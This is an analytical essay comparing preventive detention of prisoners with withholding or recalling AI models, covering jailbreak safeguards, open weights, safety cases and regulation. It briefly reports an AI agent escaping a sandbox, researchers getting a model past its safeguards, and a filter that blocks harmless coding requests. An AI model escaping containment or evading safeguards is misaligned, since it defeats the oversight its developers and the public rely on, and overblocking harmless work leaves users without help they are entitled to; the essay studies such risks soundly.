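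Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners. Separate AI systems check Fable's conversations and pass requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This affects fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

Two months of use by vetted defenders could reveal little about how attackers would treat a public model, so the case for release depended on these safeguards. In over 1,000 hours, outside testers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. If each hour were an independent trial, the 3/*n* rule would put the success rate below about one per 330 hours. Attackers who together spent 1,000 hours a week could still find up to three universal jailbreaks a week. Britain's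 AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable, and relied on detecting attacks before they spread.

A US government order led to a recall within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison (2026), whose program tested the connection about every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. A developer can thus withdraw a hosted model from public use in less than five hours.

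Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this recall was justified. It argues that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the method exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. If Anthropic is right, the recall was a false positive that also took Mythos 5 away from people defending important software.

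Anthropic restored public access on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Mythos itself is still available only under conditions. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security teams, and in November the newest version was still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic has widened access several times, but it has not said what finding would lead it to end the restrictions.

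### Why published weights cannot come back

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it cannot find the copies others have downloaded to private machines. It also cannot replace a faulty filter, because users can run the model without one.

*T* then has no fixed limit in the exposure formula. Suppose a model has a million users and causes one incident per 10 million users each day. If the developer hosts the model and can stop it within 10 days, the expected harm is one incident. If the weights are public and the same number of people use them for ten years, it is 365 incidents. The total could be smaller if users moved to newer models or defences improved, and larger if someone retrained the model for attacks.

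*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

One proposal is to set tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as researchers now apply for access to sensitive medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biological weapons.

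The verified tier is riskier than the sandbox because every approved download is another copy that could leak. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.1 percent chance a year of losing control of their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent a year. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and they leaked online within about two weeks. The sandbox is therefore safer for a model that might need to be recalled, although it limits what researchers can study.

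Özcan and colleagues also want developers to build protection into the weights, for example by removing dangerous knowledge or making safeguards harder to train away. They concede these methods are at an early stage. Until someone shows that one of them survives determined retraining, publishing the weights has to meet the standard for a permanent release.

### What recall depends on

Conditional release works when harm shows early, somebody is watching for it, recall is possible and the decision maker is willing to use it. An attacker could use a model to find a flaw in a power company's software and wait a year before exploiting it. Anthropic would normally have deleted the conversation by then, because it keeps this traffic for only 30 days. Longer storage would help investigators but reduce users' privacy. A developer has to catch the request itself to guard against harms this slow.

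Recall may also come too late for people already exposed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues mention Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle disease, which came under scrutiny after several children died following treatment. Doctors can stop giving a gene therapy to new patients, but they cannot remove it from a child who has had it.

Willingness to recall a person or product depends largely on who loses by it. Probation officers, like parole boards, have more to fear from leaving a man free than from locking him up. A drug company loses its sales when the FDA withdraws a drug, and it can hire lawyers to delay the decision. Officials therefore tend to recall prisoners too readily and drugs too slowly. AI developers are more like drug companies, particularly once customers have built their work around a model.

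Setting the trigger for a recall before release makes the recall harder to delay. After the Fable recall, Anthropic proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. To prevent grave harm, countermeasures would have to start when someone attempts such an attack or a method for it is proven, before anyone has carried it out.

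## What justifies acting on harm that has not happened

An IPP prisoner who has finished his tariff has served his punishment, so the state can justify keeping him in prison only by what he might do next. This is called preventive detention. A developer that withholds a model also acts on harm that has not happened, but it does not detain anyone. Most of the moral arguments about acting on future harm were made about people, and only some of them apply to products.

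### Who should carry the risk

The best-known British defence of preventive detention is *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (Floud and Young, 1981), which set out the case made by a Howard League working party. If a man may be dangerous, somebody has to bear a risk whatever the state does. Unknown members of the public may become his victims if he goes free, and he may lose years of his life for nothing if he stays in prison. Floud and Young argue that the state may justly move the risk from the public to him.

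Bottoms and Brownsword (1982), in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report*, list four conditions for holding an offender to prevent future harm. He must threaten grave harm, be at fault, and have caused or risked grave harm before, and there must be no less restrictive way of dealing with him. The argument is that somebody will suffer undeservedly whether or not he is held, and that a man who has already done grave harm has less right than a stranger to be spared that risk, not that a harmless man deserves to be held.

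The working party meant this for very few people. Floud's later article with the same title, *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1982), describes a plan to drastically cut maximum sentences for all offences and keep long protective sentences for a small number of offenders. The working party thought its approach could have produced about 140 such sentences in 1978, a figure that Bottoms and Brownsword considered unsubstantiated. England later introduced a sentence based on dangerousness with much looser conditions, and courts were soon passing about 120 a month.

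### What the trade-off implies

Let *W* be the cost of detaining a harmless person, *M* the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that this person is dangerous. By the same reasoning as the earlier cut-off for release, detention is justified on balance only if

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *W*/*M*

Under an old maxim, convicting one innocent man is worse than letting ten guilty men escape. If wrongly detaining a man is likewise ten times as bad as failing to detain a dangerous one, detention is justified only when *p*, the probability that the man is dangerous, is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent.

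We can also use the formula to calculate, from the probability at which a state detains people, how bad it must think a missed offender is compared with a wrongful detention. In the review by Fazel and colleagues, 41 percent of the people flagged in the median sample were violent. Since 0.41/0.59 is 0.69, anyone who would detain all of them must think that a wrongful detention is at most 0.69 times as bad as a missed offender.

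Miller and Morris would still use predictions if the state had to detain three people to prevent one violent crime. *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (von Hirsch, 1972) cites a forecast for young Californian offenders that would have flagged eight harmless people for each violent one.

| Basis for detention | Probability of danger | Highest *W*/*M* that justifies it | How bad a missed offender must be, compared with a wrongful detention |
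|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim of the ten guilty men | 91% | 10 | At least a tenth as bad |
| Tools reviewed by Fazel and colleagues | 41% | 0.69 | At least 1.4 times as bad |
| Miller and Morris | 33% | 0.5 | At least twice as bad |
| Forecast cited by von Hirsch | 11% | 0.125 | At least 8 times as bad |

Even a ratio of 1.4 may be hard to justify, because "violence" in those studies could include threats and minor assaults, and few people would think a minor assault worse than years of wrongful imprisonment. The 41 percent is also an average over everyone rated moderate or high risk. Those rated moderate are presumably less likely to be violent, so justifying their detention requires a higher ratio. If only 5 percent of the whole group would be violent, about 7 percent of the people flagged by the same tools would be, and missing an offender would have to be about 13 times as bad as wrongly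 detaining someone.

### Why von Hirsch rejects the calculation

Von Hirsch thinks this is the wrong way to decide. Accepting weaker evidence might let courts convict many more guilty people and only a few more innocent ones, but we would still not allow it. He imagines a man who has served the maximum sentence for robbery. Everyone would object to keeping him in prison for a murder he did not commit, and von Hirsch thinks we should also object to keeping him there to prevent one he would never commit.

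A preventive system with eight false positives for each true one is wrong about most of the people it holds. Trials are also known to convict some innocent people, but they are designed to come as close to certainty as possible.

Better prediction would not satisfy von Hirsch either. If forecasts of crime became as accurate as criminal trials, the state would have no reason to wait for a conviction and could detain anyone predicted to commit a crime. He objects that people could no longer stay out of prison by obeying the law, as they can under ordinary criminal law, because officials could detain them for what they seemed inclined to do before they had the chance to choose otherwise. He also objects that a government could turn the system against people it disliked, since small changes to the data or the equations could alter who was detained, and few outsiders would notice.

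In von Hirsch's view, the law treats people as able to choose, whether or not they really have free will, because this limits how far the state can intrude on their lives. He accepts that some people will choose badly and that others will suffer for it, just as societies already accept that free speech may lead to violence.

He then argues that an earlier conviction makes no difference once the man has finished his punishment, because the man should have the same right as anyone else to stay free until he commits another crime. The state could call the extra years part of his punishment, but punishment has to be in proportion to the crime, and people who commit equally serious crimes should not get grossly unequal terms. Nicola Padfield, a law professor quoted by O’Thomson, similarly objects that indefinite detention ignores fairness and proportionality in all but the most exceptional circumstances.

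Slobogin replies that nobody can measure what a crime deserves. His example is a man with schizophrenia who killed a young woman and received six years. One could argue that he deserved longer because he killed intentionally and hid the body, or that a court should have acquitted him by reason of insanity. This shows that desert is imprecise, but it can still set limits. We may not know exactly what Thomas White deserved for stealing a mobile phone, but it was surely less than 13 years.

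### Quarantine and the right to be presumed harmless

Quarantine seems to show that a state may confine people who have done nothing wrong, which makes it a difficult case for the four conditions. Someone with a dangerous infection may not be at fault and may never have harmed anyone. Under the four conditions he should go free, yet most people accept that he can be quarantined.

Floud and Young deal with this by adding that people have a right to be presumed free of harmful intentions. Quarantine does not violate that right, because nobody accuses an infected person of intending harm. But Bottoms and Brownsword point out that, to reconcile the two principles, Floud and Young have to apply the argument about redistributing risk only to criminal sentencing. That argument then no longer explains why quarantine is acceptable.

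Slobogin has a better explanation, which is that an infected person endangers others simply by being among them, and no threat of punishment can change that. A robber can decide not to rob again, so detaining the robber overrides a choice in a way that quarantine does not. Slobogin would allow preventive detention outside the criminal justice system only for people whom punishment cannot deter, including some with severe mental illness. That would not cover an ordinary robber on an IPP sentence.

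Quarantine is also usually short. Suppose that 100 people have met someone with a deadly disease, that five of them are infected, and that all 100 must stay apart for two weeks. The other 95 lose two weeks without protecting anyone, which many of us would accept. Holding a man for 13 years takes about 340 times as long. If the burden of detention rises in proportion to its length, the same 5 percent chance would justify holding him only if the harm were 340 times as bad as the harm quarantine prevents.

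Bottoms and Brownsword propose a different test, based on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights. Under this theory, the state must treat everyone with equal concern and respect, and only a competing right can override an individual's right. Detention is certain to take away the offender's freedom, but release only might endanger somebody else, so his right normally takes priority. The exception is usually called a "vivid danger", a threat so serious and likely that another person's right to safety is really at stake. This test can also allow quarantine, because it does not depend on whether the person intends harm.

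The test treats each person separately. If 100 men each have a 5 percent chance of committing a grave offence, it is over 99 percent likely that at least one of them will. But no single man is a vivid danger, so the state may not hold any of them. The theory does not specify how probable an offence must be before the danger becomes vivid. The threshold must be somewhere short of certainty, because a prediction never gives more than a possibility.

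### Detention that depends on risk

Slobogin proposes a risk threshold by comparing prison with police stops. In American law, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which judges put at roughly 20 to 30 percent certainty, to stop somebody in the street, and the stop may last about 20 minutes. He infers that prison should require more, perhaps a greater than 50 percent risk of a serious offence, and that the required risk should rise the longer a person is held. A 50 percent threshold is justified only if releasing someone who goes on to offend is at least as bad as detaining someone who would not have.

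This requirement is stricter than it sounds. Slobogin says a common kind of tool can identify 80 percent of those who would offend while wrongly flagging 30 percent of the others. The people it flags have at least a 50 percent risk of offending only if at least 27 percent of the whole group would offend. The tool could therefore hardly ever justify prison for rare and grave offences. In those cases, Slobogin would use less drastic measures, such as electronic tags and close supervision.

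He also disputes the maxim about ten guilty men. If many of the guilty men would go on to cause serious harm, freeing them does more harm than the maxim assumes. Detaining a harmless man may also do less harm than a wrongful conviction if reviewers regularly reconsider his case and can discover the mistake. But they can do this only if they have new evidence, and for many IPP prisoners there was very little.

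Slobogin thinks fixed sentences cause injustices of their own, because they release some men who then attack someone and hold others long after they have become safe. He later cited an estimate, from an audit of prisons in three American states, that about half the prisoners could leave if danger to the community were the only reason for keeping them. Sentencing by risk might therefore reduce imprisonment, although IPP increased it.

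*Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) gives desert a larger role. The crime would determine a range of sentences, and prisoners would leave at the lower end unless a statistical tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Miller and Morris take a similar position, using desert to set the upper and lower limits and prediction only to choose a sentence within those limits. Most IPP prisoners who have never been released would be free under either plan, because they have already served far longer than their crimes deserved.

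Limiting a sentence to what the prisoner deserves seems right for nearly all prisoners. It is hardest to defend when a man has served the longest sentence he deserves and is almost certain to kill. An exception for vivid danger would let the state keep him. Von Hirsch would release him, and would have to defend that decision to the man's victims.

### When the possible harm is enormous

Under this rule, detention is justified when the probability that a person will offend is at least *W*/(*W* + *M*), where *W* is how bad a wrongful detention is and *M* is how bad a missed offender is. If *M* is 10 times *W*, the threshold is about 9 percent, and if *M* is 1,000 times *W*, it is about 0.1 percent. This is sensible up to a point, since a small chance that a man will bomb a station should worry us more than the same chance that he will burgle a house.

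Weighing expected harms, without a limit, would justify detaining almost anyone. Suppose one adult in a country of 50 million adults will cause a catastrophe as bad as 100 million wrongful detentions, and nobody can tell which one. Each adult has a one in 50 million chance of being that person. This is above the cut-off for detention, which is about one in 100 million, so everybody would be detained.

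Floud and Young argue that public fear turns a risk into a danger from which citizens have a right to be protected. Bottoms and Brownsword object that an irrational panic could then justify mass detention.

The obvious remedy is a limit that applies however bad the harm might be. This could be a minimum probability of harm, a requirement that the person has already done something criminal or imminently dangerous, or a maximum term based on what the person deserves. Each has drawbacks. With a minimum of 50 percent, the state could not detain a man who had a 30 percent chance of releasing a deadly virus. It could still watch him, keep him out of laboratories and prosecute him if his preparations broke the law. These measures might prevent most of the danger while harming him much less than detention would if he is in fact harmless.

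### What the state owes the people it holds

A man held only to protect others loses his freedom for their benefit, so they plausibly owe him something. Slobogin reports that several writers think the state should pay people held this way. Slobogin agrees with Richard Lippke that this is politically infeasible, and proposes treatment as compensation instead, because it may help prisoners get out sooner.

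The justification for detention therefore depends partly on the quality of treatment. Slobogin cites an international review in which treatment was associated with a fall in sexual reoffending from 17 to 10 percent. The later English evaluation found slightly more reoffending among men who had taken the course. A state that detains people past their tariff and offers them no course, or an ineffective one, has not compensated them even by Slobogin's standard.

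Better living conditions are another form of compensation. Miller and Morris describe an older English law under which habitual criminals who had finished their sentences stayed in custody but received more recreation and comforts, because the state was no longer punishing them. By contrast, IPP prisoners past their tariff generally remain in ordinary prisons. Von Hirsch objects that even in a pleasant institution, a man would lose his freedom, have to live with people who might really be dangerous, and carry the stigma of being a potential criminal.

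In the earlier prison example, releasing a harmless man was better than holding him by 50, and releasing a dangerous one was worse by 100, so the cut-off was 33 percent. If decent conditions reduced the 50 to 30 at little expense, the cut-off would fall to 23 percent and the state could justify holding more people. A cash payment would not move the cut-off, because if the public pays 20 and the prisoner gains 20, the total loss is still 50. Payment does make detention fairer to those already held, and it gives taxpayers a reason to ask whether all of them need to be there. Neither kind of compensation answers von Hirsch, because a man the state has no right to hold can still object when it treats him well.

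### Which arguments apply to drugs and AI models

Whether a product deserves to be restricted does not matter. Withholding a drug does not punish the drug, and keeping a model on a server does not harm the model, on the usual assumption that it has no interests of its own. A product also has no right to be presumed harmless, so a regulator can require its maker to prove that it is safe without wronging the product. In this respect a dangerous model is more like an infection than a robber, because it can do harm without being at fault.

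Wrongly refusing to release a product still harms people. A patient may die waiting for a drug that would have saved her, which is as grave as a long wrongful imprisonment. *W* is therefore above zero for products, even though nobody goes to prison. Withholding an AI model usually does less harm, particularly if users can turn to another one, but the harm could also be grave if the model would have stopped an attack on a hospital.

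Von Hirsch's point about choice also applies when a developer restricts everyone because a few users might misuse a model. The restriction treats harmless users as potential offenders. But a user loses minutes rather than years when a request is refused, so a much smaller chance of harm can justify the refusal. Slobogin's rule that the burden should be proportional to the risk applies here with little change, as does his preference for the least drastic measure that works.

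Drugs and models differ most in who takes the risk. A patient who is told what is known about a drug can accept its dangers for its possible benefits, since both fall mainly on her. A user who agrees to a model's terms can accept risks to himself, but he cannot consent for a power company that someone else attacks with the same model. The case for giving dying patients early access to drugs with uncertain effects therefore does not apply to publishing a model with strong hacking skills.

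Suppose that releasing a model brings its users a benefit worth 10 and does outsiders an expected harm of 3. The net gain is 7, but the outsiders only lose. If the developer and its users had to pay for the damage, they could cover the 3 and still be better off, which would answer much of the objection to imposing that harm on outsiders. Payment can make up for stolen money or a few days of lost business, but it can't compensate a patient who dies when a hospital's systems fail.

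Floud and Young's question about who should bear the risk is easier to answer for a developer than for a prisoner. The developer chose to build the model and expects to profit from it, so it has a weaker claim to be protected from loss than the people the model might harm. Delaying release costs the developer money, which is a less serious loss than the freedom a prisoner loses in detention. Nobody can ask everyone who might be harmed for consent, so the closest substitute is a decision by a body accountable to them.

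## Who reviews the decision, and by what standard

A body that answers to the public needs somebody to check its decisions. Checking them is difficult when nobody knows the true risk, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. Suppose a parole board puts a man's risk of a grave offence at 5 percent and releases him. A reviewer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this estimate was right and a 20 percent chance that the true risk was 20 percent. The reviewer's confidence in the board's estimate falls to 50 percent if the man offends and rises only to 83 percent if he doesn't, so neither outcome settles whether the estimate was right.

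Reviewers therefore usually check how the decision was made and justified, rather than whether it was right. In a review of procedure, they ask whether the decision maker had the power to decide, gathered the evidence it needed and heard the person affected. In a review of reasons, they ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can also compare the forecasts from many decisions with what happened, but courts almost never do this.

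### Procedure and the right to a fresh hearing

John Worboys, a London taxi driver, received an IPP sentence in 2009 for drugging and sexually attacking passengers. At the end of 2017 the Parole Board decided to release him, and two of his victims challenged the decision. The High Court quashed it in March 2018, holding that the Board should have looked into evidence that he had attacked many more women, if only to test his own account. The court did not find that Worboys was dangerous. That November a new panel considered the missing evidence and refused to release him, so reviewing the procedure changed the result.

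Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles detained people to have a court decide speedily whether their detention is lawful, and order their release if it is not. For a prisoner on a fixed sentence, the trial normally satisfies this requirement. A prisoner who has served his minimum term (the tariff) is kept in custody because of his dangerousness, which can change, so he is entitled to new reviews at reasonable intervals.

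The reviewing body must also be independent and able to order release. Robert Weeks was 17 when he robbed a pet shop of 35 pence with a starting pistol, and a judge gave him a life sentence. In 1987 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Parole Board's review of his case was inadequate because the Board could only advise the government. After a similar ruling in 1990, Parliament gave the Board power to order the release of such prisoners.

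IPP prisoners get a review at least every two years. If reviews are two years apart, a prisoner who becomes safe at a random time between them waits a year on average for the next one. Yearly reviews would halve that wait. In *Oldham v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court found that two years between reviews was too long for a man who had finished his courses in eight months.

The three men in *James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom* (2012) had IPP sentences with tariffs of under two years. Their tariffs expired while they were in local prisons that did not offer the courses they needed to show reduced risk, so more frequent reviews would not have helped them. The European Court held that their detention after the tariffs expired was arbitrary, and so breached Article 5(1), until the authorities took steps to give them access to suitable courses. It awarded them between €3,000 and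 €8,000 each.

The European Court did not find any of the three prisoners safe, and its ruling left the IPP sentence in force. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the remedy for this kind of failure is damages, not release. The state can therefore keep a prisoner in custody for lack of evidence that he is safe, even when it has violated his rights by denying him the chance to produce that evidence.

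### Whether preventive detention is punishment

Courts also review whether a state may detain someone preventively at all. Two leading cases concerned men who committed their crimes before their governments changed the law, and the courts reached opposite results.

In 1986 a German court sentenced a man to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention, which the law then limited to ten years for a first period. Germany abolished the limit in 1998, including for people already detained, and its courts kept him beyond the ten years. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this breached his right to liberty, because his continued detention no longer resulted from the original conviction. Partly because he lived in an ordinary prison on much the same terms as convicted prisoners, the court also treated the detention as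 a penalty, which Germany could not increase after the crime.

In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1994 Kansas law that let the state indefinitely confine people whose "mental abnormality" made them likely to commit sexual violence. Leroy Hendricks, who had abused children for decades, was about to finish a prison sentence. He testified that only his death would guarantee that he never abused a child again. The Court held, five to four, that the confinement was civil rather than punitive, so Kansas could apply the law to him. The majority relied partly on his right to a yearly review and to release once he was no longer dangerous. The dissenters pointed out that Kansas had offered him no treatment until his sentence was over, which made the confinement look like more punishment.

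The European Court looked at how the state treated the man it detained, while the American majority gave more weight to Kansas's declared purpose. The European approach protects prisoners better, since a government can always declare a purpose. It also had more effect on how people were held. In 2011 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the country's rules on preventive detention and required treatment and living conditions clearly different from prison. German courts now review each case every year for the first ten years and every nine months after that. About 20 American states have laws like the one in Kansas.

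Kansas had to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that Hendricks was *likely* to offend, not that he would. The English law on IPP did not mention any burden or standard of proof for its presumption that some repeat offenders were dangerous.

### Six old findings of danger

In June 2026 the Court of Appeal (2026) gave its reasons in *R v Davis and others*, a case about six men given indeterminate sentences when they were between 15 and 21. The judges asked whether the original judge had made an error of law, given what he knew at the time, rather than whether the men were dangerous in 2026.

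Appeal courts were reluctant to change the weight a sentencing judge had given a factor, but they wanted evidence that the judge had actually considered the offender's age and maturity. All sentencing judges had guidance from 2005 that young people can change faster than adults. A judge with a choice of sentences also had to consider them from the least severe upward and choose the first that would protect the public.

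| Appellant | Age | Main offence | Tariff | Finding of danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 19 | Showing a gun to cause fear | 9 months | Rejected | 18 months' imprisonment |
| Tolbert | 15 | Robbery with an imitation gun | 30 months | Rejected | 5 years' detention |
| McLaren | 21 | Robberies, one with serious injury | 42 months | Upheld | 7 years' custody, 5 on licence |
| Webster | 15 | Rape and aggravated burglary | 5 years | Upheld | 5 years' custody, 8 on licence |
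| O'Neill | 20 | Rape | 4 years | Upheld | 8 years' custody, 8 on licence |
| Hibbert | 16 | Sexual assaults | 2 years | Not challenged | Adjourned for psychiatric evidence |

(The ages are those at sentence, and the tariffs leave out deductions for time already spent in custody.)

Davis had gone to the home of a friend who was seeing his former girlfriend, and had shown the friend's mother a pellet gun. According to his record, he had threatened people before but had never physically harmed anyone. The sentencing judge cited his immaturity and unstable life as signs of danger. The Court of Appeal held that his immaturity should have counted against a finding of danger, because he would probably grow out of it. An earlier panel of the same court had refused his appeal in 2007, so two panels reviewing the same finding 19 years apart disagreed.

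In the clearest case, the judge apparently did not realise until after sentencing Tolbert that he was 15. The judge had applied a presumption of dangerousness that covered only adults, and neither side's barrister corrected him. Any competent check of procedure would have caught these errors, but Tolbert did not appeal until 2025.

McLaren's case shows that a review of reasons can allow opposite decisions. The appeal judges called the case borderline and said that the sentencing judge could lawfully have found McLaren dangerous or not dangerous. They upheld the finding that he was dangerous but replaced the sentence, because the law had changed five weeks before the hearing and nothing showed that the judge knew he now had a choice. On the day he sentenced McLaren, the judge gave a fixed term to McLaren's younger brother, who had a worse record of violence. Comparing similar cases can expose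 a weak decision even when nobody knows the true risk in either case.

O'Neill's indeterminate sentence came closest to being upheld. The appeal judges admitted that they could not know whether a fixed term would have protected the public, but concluded that the sentencing judge "should have taken the risk". They accepted that a decision can be right even though it may end badly, which official bodies seldom say about dangerous people.

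The ruling covers only people who were young when they received these sentences. It came between 16 and 20 years after the five successful appellants were sentenced. By then, the Parole Board had released all five at least once, but four were back in custody. The fixed sentences that replaced their original ones had already run out.

### Safety cases

A reviewer can examine the reasons for a decision only if the decision maker recorded them. In the IPP cases, the appeal judges had transcripts of what each sentencing judge had said. For an AI release, the nearest equivalent is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and recommends them for AI both within companies and in government regulation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli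 and Morgan (2026) tie the argument to a particular context, so a case for offering a model as a hosted service would not justify publishing its weights.

The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The smaller claims might be that the training does not reward misconduct, that the sandbox will contain the model, and that the monitors will catch an escape in time. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim instead of the general impression that the company was careful.

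The structure also shows how doubts combine. Suppose a main claim rests on four smaller ones, and the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, with independent doubts. If the main claim needs all four, the chance that they are all true is about 81 percent. If any one is enough, the chance that at least one is true is over 99.99 percent. A good safety case makes clear whether the main claim needs all the smaller claims or just one.

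OpenAI published guidelines for its own use on 28 September 2026, just after its agent escaped from a sandbox. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward). It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

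*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes the internal review set out in the guidelines. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then read the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors and the board's safety committee must have enough access to check the claims. If staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically, which did not happen in September.

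Asking somebody to argue the other side is a sensible protection against a one-sided file, and the three vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to continue it. But everyone with a veto is an executive of the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

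OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice.

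### Who sees the evidence and who can stop a release

Outsiders now see much more of this evidence than they did a year ago, but few of them can act on it. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

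thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something in conversation with an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so.

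These terms are better than silence, since readers will at least know where something is missing. But thezvi is right that access "as needed" is less than Sam Altman promised, because an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The published terms give the evaluators no power to stop a release, so their influence depends on what they publish and who reads it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and sees what they choose to provide. It can warn developers and publish results. It cannot forbid a model's release or require developers to provide one for testing.

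The European Commission has had stronger powers under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch, so these powers are mainly useful for recalling a model, which is too late once the weights are public. They also only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under European and Californian law, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

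The Associated Press reported that the White House accord six companies signed in September provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Under an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, a company cannot simply stop taking part in audits. But if the auditor can only report, and the law gives no one else the power to act on the report, the developer still decides whether to release the system.

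Amodei wants Congress to fill this gap with compulsory testing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed private testers would run the tests. His plan would be the first of these arrangements to let a public authority veto an American developer's launch.

In thezvi's view, a developer could treat compulsory tests as a formality and satisfy the rules only on paper, and Anthropic already writes one safety framework for Californian law and another that it actually follows. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid case-by-case review and its hardest judgements about risk, but somebody would still have to decide which models it covered.

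Neither proposal will pass easily. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 votes needed to get an AI bill through the Senate are probably within reach after the November elections. But President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted in favour.

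| | IPP prisoner | Drug with accelerated approval | AI model in the United States | AI model in the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | Parole Board | FDA | Developer | Developer |
| Evidence | Reports by prison, probation and psychologists, and a hearing | Company's trials | Developer's tests, sometimes outside evaluators | The same, plus any tests by the Commission |
| Interval of review | At most two years | Progress reports every 180 days | Mostly up to the developer | When the Commission asks |
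| Who may appeal | Prisoner or Justice Secretary, and in some cases victims through the courts | Manufacturer | Nobody has a general right to | Developer, against the Commission |
| Who can overrule | Board on reconsideration, or the High Court | Head of the FDA, or the courts | Company's board, or the government in special cases | Commission, backed by fines |

The American government overruled one release, that of Claude Fable 5, but gave no details of its concern. Its order would therefore have failed the kind of review that the Court of Appeal applied to Davis's judge. The table also shows that people who might be harmed by a model have less standing than Worboys's victims had. For example, a hospital that fears an attack has no general right to make a developer reconsider a model's launch.

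### Checking many decisions together

A long series of forecasts can reveal errors that no single case would. Suppose a parole board releases 200 people and estimates that each has a 5 percent chance of offending. If the board is right, about 10 will offend, and the chance that 16 or more will is only about 4 percent. If the true risk is 10 percent, that chance is 86 percent. An auditor who investigates when 16 or more people offend would therefore usually notice that the board's estimates were half the true risk, without having to decide whether any one release was a mistake.

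Being right on average is not enough, because a board could give everyone the same number. The Brier score, introduced by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, also rewards telling people apart. If *f* is the forecast for each person and *o* is 1 if he offended and 0 if he did not, then for *N* people

Brier score = sum of (*f* − *o*)² / *N*

and lower is better. Suppose 10 of 100 released people offend. A panel that gave everyone 10 percent scores 0.09. Another panel gave 20 of them 40 percent, of whom 8 offended, and the other 80 of them 2.5 percent, of whom 2 offended. It scores about 0.07. Both panels had the right total, but the second knew more about whom to watch.

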